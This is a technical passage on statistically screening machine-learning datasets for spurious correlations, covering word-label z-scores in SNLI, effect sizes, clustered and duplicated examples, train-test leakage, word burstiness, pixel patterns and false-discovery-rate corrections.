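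Some of the words that *Competency Problems* flagged in SNLI are strongly tied to a label. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 training examples in which "nobody" appears with the label "contradiction" and only 13 with any other label. But the words with the highest z-scores for "neutral" (the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second) were "for" and "to", and the top word for "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) was "there". Words this common reach high z-scores even when they deviate only slightly from the baseline. A word that occurs 1,000 times in SNLI passes the threshold if about 41% of its occurrences have the same label, but one that occurs 100,000 times needs only 34.1%, less than one percentage point above the baseline.

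A random sample of 24% of the training data had far fewer flagged words, even though the sentences came from the same writers and the biases were the same size. Z-scores fall by about half with 24% of the data, so a word would need a z-score of around 10 in the full dataset to have an even chance of passing the same threshold in the sample.

The paper also tested whether trained models had learned these associations. It took words that occurred at least 20 times, assigned each to the label for which its z-score was highest, and selected the 50 words with the highest and the 50 with the lowest z-scores for each label. It then gave a language model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the word's label. This probability was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage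 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a dataset for a similar task with about a hundredth as much data, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

These differences suggest that the SNLI model learned the associations. However, the paper acknowledges that a lone word is a very unnatural input and that the model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence. The gap between SNLI and RTE is harder to interpret because the researchers used a different model for each. Designing a screen also requires knowing how strong an association must be before a model learns it. The averages don't show this, because ranking by z-score groups strongly skewed words with very common words that are only slightly skewed.

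### Significance and size

The SNLI results are what we should expect from language. *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) argues that people never choose words at random, so a hypothesis of no association is never exactly true and enough data will almost always refute it. The same problem occurs in information systems research, where samples often exceed 10,000 observations. *Too Big to Fail*, a commentary on that field, found that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. It explains that p-values in very large samples go quickly to zero, even for effects of no practical importance.

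Two words can have the same z-score even if one predicts the label much better than the other. "Nobody" appears in 2,381 examples, 2,368 of them contradictions, which gives it a z-score of about 68. It almost settles the label by itself. An imaginary word that appears in 100,000 examples, 43.5% of them contradictions, would have the same z-score but be a much weaker clue to the label.

The weaker association may still matter more for the model's overall score. A model that knew nothing else and guessed "contradiction" whenever it saw "nobody" would get 2,368 examples right, compared with about 794 without the association, a gain of about 1,570. For the common word, the gain would be about 10,200. A screen should therefore report both the strength of each association and the number of examples it affects. Strength matters more when the concern is individual cases, such as the untreated patients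 in the chest X-ray example, while the number of affected examples matters more for estimating how far overall accuracy is inflated.

### Choosing a minimum effect size

There is no general rule for how strong an association must be to count as a problem. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to definitions of spurious correlation that depend on a feature being highly informative, because someone still has to decide what counts as high. That decision is easier to defend if the analyst makes it before seeing the results and bases it on what would happen if the association no longer held.

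One way to judge the size of a bias is to estimate how much accuracy a model could lose by relying on it. If 60% of the examples containing a word are positive in a balanced dataset, a rule that guesses "positive" whenever the word appears is right 60% of the time. Where the association no longer holds, the rule is right 50% of the time. The 10-point difference estimates the loss on examples with the word for a model that uses only the word. A model that also uses the rest of the text may lose less, and the loss would be larger if the association reversed. Someone who can accept a loss of up to 5 points on these examples would set the minimum share for flagging a word at 55%.

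Comparing a bias with earlier measurements on similar data gives a rough sense of its size. Serrano and colleagues calculated how far the average word's label shares were from an even split. The figure was 0.154 for QQP, where the task is to spot duplicate questions, 0.057 for SNLI, and 0.042 for QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. They then trained three copies of a large pre-trained language model on each dataset and looked at test examples containing the most skewed words. On SNLI and QQP, every copy was more accurate when the example had the word's usual label, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁶. On QNLI, the least skewed of the three, the evidence was weaker, with p-values of 0.006, 0.02 and 0.05.

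An average deviation of about 0.04 is not necessarily safe, because one model may exploit a bias that another ignores. A smaller network trained on QNLI without pre-training showed a clear bias, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶¹. These p-values show only that the models are biased, not how much the bias affects accuracy. The averages are also not strictly comparable, because SNLI has three labels while the other datasets have two, and a dataset with unequal label frequencies will appear more skewed by this measure.

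Once the analyst has chosen a minimum, the significance test can use it directly. The usual test asks whether a word's share is above *p*₀. To find out whether it is above *p*₀ by more than a margin *δ*, replace *p*₀ with *p*₀ + *δ* throughout the formula:

*z* = (observed share − *p*₀ − *δ*) / √((*p*₀ + *δ*)(1 − *p*₀ − *δ*) / *n*)

With two balanced labels and a margin of 5 points, the minimum share is 55%. The word with *r* = 0.1 has a true share of 52.6%, so it will almost never be flagged, however often it occurs. A word with a true share of 60% reaches the threshold at about 2,400 occurrences, compared with about 600 against the ordinary baseline of 50%. The stricter test therefore misses more of the rarer words that exceed the minimum.

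A less strict option is to keep the ordinary test and require the observed share to be above the minimum. This lets through some words that exceed the minimum only by luck. Sorting features by the lower end of a confidence interval avoids choosing between the two rules. By that measure, "nobody" scores about 99% and the imaginary common word 43.2%, although their z-scores are equal. Giles (2016) lists similar advice from an earlier draft of *Too Big to Fail*: report effect sizes and confidence intervals, and use charts. He also suggests comparing how well competing models predict data they were not fitted to.

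A minimum effect size can miss weak associations that add up. Suppose a review contains ten words that each have a bias of *r* = 0.1 towards positive reviews. Each multiplies the odds of a positive label by 1/0.9 = 1.11. If the words are otherwise independent, together they multiply the odds by 2.87, which raises the probability from 50% to 74%. A screen with a 5-point minimum would miss all ten. It is therefore worth training a simple model on only the features below the minimum and checking whether it predicts the label better than chance.

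### When single words are legitimate evidence

The main objection to the competency assumption is that a model should learn some strong associations, and setting a minimum does not answer it. Eisenstein considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset whose reviewers like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews, and the competency assumption does not distinguish between them. But other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, while it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

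He then uses a toy language to show how rarely the assumption can hold. Every sentence consists of a dish, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. These parts are all uncorrelated with sentiment only if reviewers like every dish equally, use negation equally often in positive and negative reviews, and use favourable adjectives as often in negative reviews ("wasn't delicious") as in positive ones. The last two conditions can both hold only if half of all sentences contain a negation. If reviewers negate one sentence in ten, whatever their opinion, and write equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective will be positive. In a large dataset, that correlation would produce a very large z-score even though nobody had introduced a bias.

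*Competency Problems* accepts that relying on "amazing" helps classify film reviews accurately, but it aims to find out whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. Competent speakers can understand almost any well-formed sentence, including those in which "amazing" is sarcastic or negated, so they do not judge sentiment by that word alone. If the word predicts the label, a machine can score well without this ability, and the dataset cannot show whether the machine has it.

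This is a good reason to balance the uses of "amazing" in a test of language understanding, but a weaker reason to remove the association from the training data of a system that will classify ordinary reviews, where it will mostly still hold. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that people rely on the usual meaning of words when context is incomplete, as it often is, and that a model should be able to do the same.

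Balancing single words across labels does not guarantee that a model learns how they combine. Take four training examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the competency assumption holds. A model can still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and it will then fail on "not very good". Extending the assumption to pairs of words would remove this shortcut, but extending it to every combination would leave nothing to learn. *Competency Problems* concedes that which features count as simple is somewhat arbitrary.

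*Competency Problems* makes an exception to its own rule. It applies the same kind of test to a grammar task, deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The verb "have" followed by the preposition "of" almost always indicates the noun, but the paper does not count this as an artefact because English grammar nearly dictates the answer. Serrano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Competency Problems*, later applied the assumption only to two kinds of task where they considered it relatively uncontroversial, judging whether one sentence follows from another and spotting duplicate questions.

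In screening, the test therefore finds candidates for a person to examine. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on correlated features that could change without changing the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* defines two quantities for this. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were replaced. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one in question. A film director's name scores low on both, so a sentiment model does not need it. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model should take it into account and errs only if it ignores the rest of the sentence.

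These quantities do not show whether a correlation will hold in other data. In SNLI, "favorite" is strongly associated with the neutral label. Serrano and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's first sentences, which describe photographs. A photograph of someone with a dog rarely shows whether it is their favourite. The neutral label is usually correct, and deleting "favorite" from the second sentence could change which label is correct, so it is reasonable for a model to use the word. But the correlation would probably be weaker if the first sentences came from diaries or interviews, in which people say what they like.

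## Counting independent examples

The tests described so far treat every example as an independent draw. The standard deviation of 1/√*n* for a chance correlation depends on this assumption, which most collections of text and images violate. Ten X-rays of one patient provide less than ten times the evidence of one, and a test that counts them as ten independent examples will make chance correlations look significant. Dependence also makes a held-out test set a weaker check, as in the heart scan studies that split their data by image instead of by patient.

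### Where dependence comes from

Examples depend on one another when they share a source. Common cases are:

- near-duplicates, such as a news report that several websites reprint with small changes
- many items by one author or annotator
- several answers to one prompt, or several ratings of one answer
- several scans of one patient, or scans of many patients from one machine
- frames of one video
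- items close together in time, such as posts about the same event

In statistics, a cluster is a set of examples that share a source. How much a cluster distorts a test depends on its size and on how similar its examples are in both the feature and the label.

### Variance inflation and effective sample size

Suppose *n* examples fall into independent clusters of *m* examples each, with the feature *x* and the label *y* each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The sample correlation is then roughly the average of the products *xᵢyᵢ*. If the feature and label are unrelated, we can derive the variance of the sample correlation in four steps.

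1. The variance is the sum of E(*xᵢyᵢxⱼyⱼ*) over all ordered pairs of examples, including each example with itself, divided by *n*². Because *x* and *y* are unrelated, each term splits into E(*xᵢxⱼ*) × E(*yᵢyⱼ*).
2. When *i* and *j* are the same example, both factors are 1. These *n* terms add up to *n*.
3. When *i* and *j* are different examples from one cluster, the factors are the within-cluster correlations ρx and ρy. There are *n*(*m* − 1) such terms, and they add up to *n*(*m* − 1)·ρx·ρy.
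4. When *i* and *j* come from different clusters, both factors are 0.

Dividing the total by *n*² gives

variance = (1/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)·ρx·ρy].

The part in square brackets is the variance inflation. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would carry as much information. An ordinary z-score has to be divided by the square root of the variance inflation.

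For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 rated chatbot conversations, 20 from each of 500 users, with half the ratings good and half bad. If ρy is 0.3, two ratings by the same user agree 65% of the time instead of 50%. A cue that is constant within each user, such as interface language, has a ρx of 1. The inflation is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the effective sample size is about 1,490. This correction reduces a z-score of 5 to about 1.9 and raises its p-value from 0.0000006 to 0.05. In a screen of 1,000 such cues, all unrelated to the ratings, about 54 would reach an uncorrected z-score of 5 by chance.

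Other cues in the same data have different effective sample sizes:

| Cue | ρx | Variance inflation | Effective sample size | A z-score of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant within each user | 1 | 6.7 | 1,490 | 1.9 |
| Strong personal habit | 0.5 | 3.85 | 2,600 | 2.5 |
| Weak personal habit | 0.1 | 1.57 | 6,370 | 4.0 |
| Unrelated to the user | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| In exactly half of every user's conversations | −1/19 | 0.7 | 14,290 | 6.0 |

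In the last row, each user is compared with themselves, so differences between users cancel out and the ordinary test is too conservative. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) shows both extremes in simulated data with 40 clusters of 10 and a within-cluster correlation of 0.77. The inflation was 7.94 for a variable constant within clusters and 0.23 for one that varied only within them.

Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the same formula for regression, with the correlation of the regression errors in place of ρy. They show that even a small correlation can matter a great deal in large clusters, using an older analysis of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 American states. The errors had a correlation of only 0.032 within states, but with an average of 387 people per state, the inflation for a state-level variable was 13.3.

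For clusters of unequal size, Cameron and Miller replace *m* − 1 with the mean size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their mean. Suppose a few people used the chatbot heavily, so that the 500 users still averaged 20 conversations but the standard deviation was 40. Then *m* − 1 would become 19 + 1,600/20 = 99, the inflation would be 30.7, and the effective sample size would be about 330.

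When the feature and the label are both constant within clusters, the effective sample size is at most the number of clusters. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) uses a public collection of 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients, each of whom has only one type of tumour. A feature that never varies within a patient, such as sex, therefore has at most 233 independent examples, and a z-score of 5 calculated as if all the images were independent shrinks to 1.4 or less.

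The formula for the largest chance correlation should also use the effective sample size. For 800 cues that are constant within each of the 500 users, the formula gives about 0.09, compared with 0.04 if all 10,000 conversations were independent.

### Models that learn the annotator

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), an early study of annotator effects in text, examined three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the examples. In each, a few people wrote most of them. MNLI, which has the same kind of task as SNLI, had 402,517 examples by 380 annotators. The other two datasets contain multiple-choice questions. OpenBookQA had 5,457 examples by 84 annotators, and CommonsenseQA had 11,096 by 132.

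The researchers first gave the language model BERT the annotator's identifier along with each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p = 0.12). They then trained BERT to identify the five most productive annotators from the text alone. Its F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for these annotators on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MNLI.

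One study tested a model on examples from annotators who had written none of its training examples. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size, for all five groups of held-out annotators. On the other datasets, accuracy was lower in only about half the cases.

A drop like this could also mean that the held-out annotators wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of each of the most productive annotators' held-out examples into the training data, one annotator at a time, while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller datasets, which would not happen if the questions were simply harder. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, perhaps because MNLI is much larger and less dominated by a few annotators.

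### Copies and patients on both sides of a split

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, for duplicates and checked the closest matches by eye. Of the 10,000 test images, 891 had a duplicate or very similar image in the training set. The usual figure of 10% also includes duplicates within the test set. One network misclassified 2.9% of the duplicated images, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. Replacing the duplicates with new photographs raised the error rates of six networks by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

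Later audits have found much more overlap. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, examined ten collections of images generated from computer programs' code. In the worst published split, 50.6% of test images had an exact or near copy in the training set. When the researchers removed the copies and retrained an image classifier on seven of the collections, its accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of them. Accuracy did not recover when they restored the extra copies of training images but not those of test images, so the smaller training set did not cause the drop.

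Copies of test items in the training data inflate a score by an amount that depends on the model and on how often the data repeats them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, studied models that learn from human ratings to score image captions. One training set contained 68.4% of the ratings in another collection's test set. They trained a model called Pearl on it with and without the shared items. Including those items improved Pearl's rank correlation with human judgments (maximum 100) by 5.2 points more on the shared items than on unseen images. For DENEB, a model whose own training set contained half the test ratings, the difference was 0.3 points and could have been chance. Pearl's training set stored each shared caption 6.4 times on average, once per rating, while DENEB's stored it once.

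The brain scans contain no exact duplicates, but there are 13 images per patient on average. Li and Oluwadare trained four networks on two sets of five folds, matched in size and in the number of each tumour type. One set kept all of a patient's images in the same fold, while the other assigned images to folds at random. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across tumour types, was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher with the random folds. For one network, it was 98.2% rather than 93.9%, which reduces the error rate by more than two thirds.

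This comparison does not prove that the networks recognised individual patients, because the two sets of folds also used different training and test images. Li and Oluwadare therefore ran a second experiment with the same test images throughout. They added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same tumour types from other people. Only one of five planned tests showed a clear difference after correction for multiple testing, so the cause remains uncertain.

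The gap can be far larger in other data. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an earlier study of tissue images in which putting tiles from the same patient in both the training and test sets inflated results by up to 41 points. This practice is still common. In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray models, only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split their data by patient.

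### Removing near-duplicates

1. Compare examples in the form the model receives, such as decoded pixels or cleaned text. In one of Larson and Leach's collections, no file occurred twice, but 14.9% of test images matched a training image pixel for pixel, because different program files can contain the same code.
2. Search for close matches too, using a perceptual hash (a short code that is similar for similar images) or the correlation between shrunken images. For text, count shared sequences of words.
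3. Choose a similarity threshold and check it on pairs of known status.
4. Join the matches into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together.
5. Keep one example from each group, or keep them all and treat each group as a cluster. Copies with conflicting labels deserve a look before anyone deletes them.
6. Only then split the data. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found 6,251 duplicates in a collection of real and fake news, and a split made before removing them left 19.4% of test documents with an exact copy in training.

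The third step needs particular care with medical images, which all look alike. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tried a common perceptual hash on chest X-rays known to contain no duplicates, and it flagged 93% of the test images. They switched to the correlation between shrunken images and compared several thresholds. The exact threshold mattered little on a collection of brain scans, where 0.98 flagged 460 test images and 0.995 flagged 432. Larson and Leach also counted how many matched pairs had different labels. If copies of one program should share a label, the proportion of such pairs is an upper limit on the rate of false matches, and it was at most 0.15% in five of seven collections.

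The score can stay stable after this cleaning even when the test set is not independent. When Vangala and colleagues removed the 460 copies, 28.8% of the test set, balanced accuracy fell by only 0.9 points on average. But 95.5% of the test images that they could trace to a patient came from patients who were also in the training set. Counting duplicates understates dependence in face recognition too. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024) reports that 5% of the images in a widely used test set had a near-duplicate in a training set, while 47% of the people in the test set also appeared in that training set.

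### Testing by cluster

Cluster-robust errors correct a significance test without any need to estimate ρx and ρy. For the association between one feature and the label:

1. Subtract the mean from the feature and from the label.
2. Multiply the two results for each example, and add up the products within each cluster. Call the total for cluster *g* *S*_*g*.
3. Calculate *z* = (sum of all *S*_*g*) / √(sum of all *S*_*g*²).

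The last step uses a single number for each cluster, so examples within a cluster can depend on one another in any way, but the clusters must be independent. Statistical software offers a regression version of this method, which can also adjust for other variables.

The count that matters is the number of clusters, however many examples they contain. The *z* in step 3 can never exceed the square root of that number, so it cannot reach 5.3, the Bonferroni threshold for 84,000 tests, with fewer than 29 clusters. Cameron and Miller put the minimum for reliable cluster-robust methods somewhere between 20 and 50 clusters of equal size. For regression, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) recommends the wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. This method simulates new labels by randomly flipping the sign of all the errors in a cluster together.

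The only change a permutation test needs is to shuffle whole clusters. If a cue is constant within users, the test shuffles the cue among users and keeps each user's ratings together. If the cue varies within users, the test swaps complete sets of ratings between users who have the same number of ratings. Having few clusters also limits this test. With ten patients, five of whom have the feature, there are only 252 ways to assign it, so the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.004 even if each patient has 1,000 scans.

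Shuffling ratings within each user tests only whether the cue predicts the rating among that user's conversations. This helps separate the cue from the users who tend to produce it, provided the order of the conversations does not matter.

A confidence interval should come from resampling whole clusters. Li and Oluwadare drew patients at random with replacement, separately for each tumour type, and kept all the images of each patient they drew. They recalculated the result for each of 5,000 samples and used the middle 95% of the values as the interval. The same procedure works for an odds ratio.

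A feature that the ordinary test flags but the clustered test does not may still be harmful. If one annotator wrote 500 contradictions and began most of them with the same phrase, the clustered test will not flag the phrase, because one person's habit is weak evidence of what other annotators would write. A model can still learn the phrase, and a random split will hide the problem. A screen should list such features separately and check them on examples from annotators who are absent from the training data.

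### Splitting by group

1. Decide what will be new when the model is in use. If it will see new patients at the same hospitals, split by patient. If it will go to new hospitals, split by hospital. For text by crowdworkers, Geva and colleagues recommend separate annotators for training and testing.
2. Join any groups that share a near-duplicate, so that no copy can cross the split.
3. Assign whole groups to the training or test part, keeping the label shares as similar as possible.
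4. Check that no identifier occurs in both parts, and search for near-duplicates across the split again.
5. Look for candidate features in the training part only.

Items close in time need a split by date, ideally with a gap between the training and test periods. Larson and Leach trained a model on malware that appeared up to January 2020 and tested it on later programs. Only 2.3% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, compared with 17% to 18% for random splits with the same number of examples per malware family. Accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 45.4% for the random splits, although part of that difference must reflect real changes in malware.

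### When nobody recorded the groups

Information about which examples share a source can sometimes be found outside the labels. A malaria collection of 27,558 cell images from about 200 slides has the slide's identifier in every filename, but *MalariaNet* reports that researchers usually split it by cell rather than by slide. Vangala and colleagues recovered missing patient identifiers by matching images to an earlier release that still contained them. Upload batches, timestamps and device serial numbers can also be used to group examples roughly.

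If none of these exist, grouping similar images or texts is a partial substitute. It catches neighbouring slices of one scan but misses dissimilar images of the same patient. For example, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes a public archive of 1,224 tissue images from 230 patients, with no identifiers. The study controls for overlap visible in the pixels and does not claim to split by patient.

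Even without patient identifiers, a screen can calculate a worst case. The archive averages 5.3 images per patient. If patients contributed similar numbers of images, the inflation is at most 5.3, which would divide a z-score by 2.3, the square root of 5.3. A feature with an ordinary z-score above 12.2 would still pass a z-score threshold of 5.3, even if all of each patient's images had the same feature value and label. For a feature with a z-score between 5.3 and 12.2, whether it passes depends on the missing identifiers, and the safest course is to collect a smaller sample that records them.

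## Handling dependence among the features of text and images

The features within an example depend on one another, even when the examples themselves are independent. A word that appears once in a document tends to appear again, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Ignoring this dependence can exaggerate the evidence for a word or hide a pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Dependence also makes it harder to tell which of several related features is the shortcut.

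### Words that come in bursts

Some words cluster in a few documents instead of spreading evenly across a collection, a pattern called burstiness. Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues (2026), in *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic*, give the example of "vote" and "candidate", which recur in news articles about elections. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work by Church that if a topical word has probability *p* of appearing in a text once, the probability of seeing it twice is about *p*/2. For a word with a *p* of 1%, that is 0.5%, or 50 times the 0.01% expected if the two occurrences were independent.

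Burstiness arises because each text has its own rate for each word. As *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) explains, one occurrence of a word suggests that its rate in that text is high, so another occurrence is more likely. The effect is stronger for rarer words.

Bag-of-words models, a common way of modelling text, reduce a document to its word counts. The usual statistical version ignores dependence among words, treating each one as an independent draw from the same distribution. The naive Bayes classifier makes this assumption within each label, so it multiplies the evidence from each occurrence. Suppose "vote" appears only in election articles, which are twice as common under one label but otherwise the same under both labels. Five occurrences of "vote" should double the odds of that label, just as one does, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 2⁵ = 32.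 *An Enhanced Model-based Approach for Short Text Clustering* (2025) cites Rennie's observation that naive Bayes classifies less well because it gives too much weight to repeated words.

Ahmed and colleagues compare the independent model with a beta-binomial model, in which each document draws its own rate for the word. A precision parameter α₀ controls how similar the rates are across documents, and a small α₀ means the word is very bursty. Each document is a cluster of words with a within-cluster correlation of 1/(α₀ + 1), so the formula for clustered examples applies. Since all the words in a document share its label, the variance inflation for documents of *m* words is 1 + (*m* − 1)/(α₀ + 1). With 200 words per document and an α₀ of 100, the inflation is about 3, so a z-score that treats the words as independent is too high by a factor of about 1.7.

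### Counting documents instead of occurrences

The test that *Competency Problems* ran on SNLI counts each appearance of a word separately, even when several are in the same example. Here are two invented words that each appear in 100 independent documents, in a collection with two equally common labels:

| | Positive documents | Positive occurrences | z-score from occurrences | z-score from documents |
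|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times in every document | 62 of 100 | 186 of 300 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 31 times in three documents, once in the other 97 | 50 of 100 | 140 of 190 | 6.5 | 0 |

For the first word, both methods give 62% positive, but counting occurrences triples the apparent sample size, which multiplies the z-score by √3 and lowers the p-value from 0.016 to 0.00003. The second word is equally common in positive and negative documents. Counting occurrences still gives it a z-score of 6.5, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 84,000 tests, because all three documents that repeat the word happen to be positive. Three documents will share a label by chance one time in four.

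Counting occurrences can inflate the z-scores of two words by very different amounts, even when the words have similar totals. *Modelling Word Burstiness in Natural Language* (2017) compares "also" and "dna" in a collection of medical texts. They occur nearly the same number of times, but "dna" is much burstier. The 216 occurrences of "also" are spread over 180 documents. If it appears at most twice in each of these, counting occurrences inflates its z-score by only about 15%.

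The SNLI results are probably also close to correct, because the examples are pairs of short sentences. If a word never occurs more than twice in an example, its z-score is at most √2 times too high, so any word above 7.0 would still pass the paper's threshold of 4.96. The choice matters much more for long reviews or articles.

Counting the documents that contain a word ignores how many times each document repeats it. That number may be a shortcut too, for example if spam repeats a product's name, and can go on the list as a separate candidate feature. Longer documents contain more distinct words, so if positive reviews tend to be longer, most words will appear to favour the positive label. Comparing documents of similar length removes most of this effect.

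### Patterns spread over many pixels

Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface under the same light, so they have similar values. In real images this correlation weakens with distance, but a simpler model, in which every pair of pixels has the same correlation, is enough to show its consequences. Gong and colleagues use this model for features in general, splitting each feature into a shared part and an individual part. For a correlation of 0.1 and pixels scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the value of pixel *i* is approximately

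*xᵢ* = √0.1 × *s* + √0.9 × *eᵢ*,

where *s* is the same for every pixel in an image and *eᵢ* is independent for each pixel.

Suppose images have 50,000 pixels, and images with a particular label carry an added pattern that changes each pixel by 0.02 standard deviations. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 50 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the pattern changes each pixel by one grey level, too little for most people to see. How well a model can detect the pattern depends on the pattern's shape.

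If the pattern makes every pixel slightly brighter, the best detector is the image's average brightness, which differs by 0.02 between the two labels. Averaging removes almost all of the variation specific to each pixel but none of the variation they share, so the average has a standard deviation of √(0.1 + 0.9/50,000) = 0.316. The separation, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation, is 0.02/0.316 = 0.06, so natural variation in brightness hides the pattern almost completely. More pixels would not help, because these 50,000 carry only as much information about overall brightness as ten independent ones.

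If the pattern instead makes alternate pixels brighter and darker, the best detector adds half the pixels, subtracts the other half and divides by 50,000. The difference between the labels is again 0.02, but the shared part cancels out, so the standard deviation falls to √(0.9/50,000) = 0.0042 and the separation rises to 4.7.

| Pattern | Difference between labels | Standard deviation of the detector | Separation | Best possible accuracy |
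|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness | 0.02 | 0.316 | 0.06 | 51% |
| Alternating pixels | 0.02 | 0.0042 | 4.7 | 99% |

A screen that tests one pixel at a time would miss the alternating pattern, because each pixel has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the label. With a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 tests at the 0.01 level, the screen would need around 270,000 images to have an even chance of flagging any particular pixel.

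A model needs far fewer images because it can combine the pixels, and it can learn the pattern from the images. One simple method subtracts the average brightness of each image from its pixels, averages the images for each label, and uses the difference between the two averages as the detector. With 4,758 images, the number in the balanced X-ray set, the random error in each pixel of this difference would be larger than the pattern. But the errors mostly cancel over 50,000 pixels, so the detector would classify about 92% of new images correctly.

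Sensors and compression can leave faint patterns in images. A sensor's pixels vary in sensitivity, so a scanner can leave a fixed texture on every image. JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels and can leave slight steps at the block edges. If one hospital supplies most of the positive images and stores them differently from other hospitals, the label correlates with these patterns. A model could then score well by recognising the hospital, even after someone has removed all visible markings.

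Preparing the images can also remove patterns from them. Some methods of shrinking an image average each pair of neighbouring pixels, which erases the alternating pattern completely but leaves coarser patterns in place. The screen should therefore examine images at the size and in the format that the model will receive.

### Corrections for multiple tests under dependence

Dependence among features also affects corrections for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is not always valid. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that the procedure controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher test statistic for a feature with no real association must never make high statistics for the other features less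 likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if no feature without a real association is negatively correlated with any other feature.

Screening words against three labels violates the positive dependence condition, because the three one-sided tests for each word have pairwise correlations of −0.5 when the labels are equally common. More generally, *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that positive dependence is often hard to verify.

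Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that works under any dependence. It divides the chosen false discovery rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, and then follows the ordinary procedure. For 84,000 tests the sum is 11.9, so a rate of 5% becomes 0.42%.

| Correction | What it limits | Dependence among features it allows | Cost for 84,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
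| Bonferroni | Chance of any false alarm | Any | Threshold divided by 84,000 |
| Permutation test using the maximum | Chance of any false alarm | Any, if the examples are interchangeable | Depends on how much the features overlap |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | False discovery rate | None, or positive | No extra cost |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any | Benjamini-Hochberg limits divided by 11.9 |

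The extra factor can make Benjamini-Yekutieli stricter than Bonferroni. In the earlier example of ten p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg flagged five features and Bonferroni two, but Benjamini-Yekutieli would flag only one. With 84,000 tests and the same 5% level for both methods, Benjamini-Yekutieli's limit is looser than Bonferroni's only from the twelfth-smallest p-value on.

For about twenty years, many statisticians believed that two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics did not need this factor, whatever their correlations. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved this with a counterexample that the language model GPT-5.6 Pro found and Dobriban checked. In the example, 96% of the features have no association, and one shared variable influences all the test statistics. Some values of this variable make the real associations look stronger,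 which loosens the procedure's threshold, and also make large statistics more common among the features with no association. The false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% when the target is 1%.

That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found worse cases. With a target of 5%, the false discovery rate can reach about 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests with some negative correlations. These are lower bounds on the worst case, which grows without limit relative to the target as the target shrinks. However, both papers construct their examples to make the procedure fail. *Multiple testing* (2026) reports that in practice the procedure often controls the rate and tends to be too cautious under strong positive dependence. Even a rate of 8% would do little harm in a screen that passes its flagged features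 to a second check.

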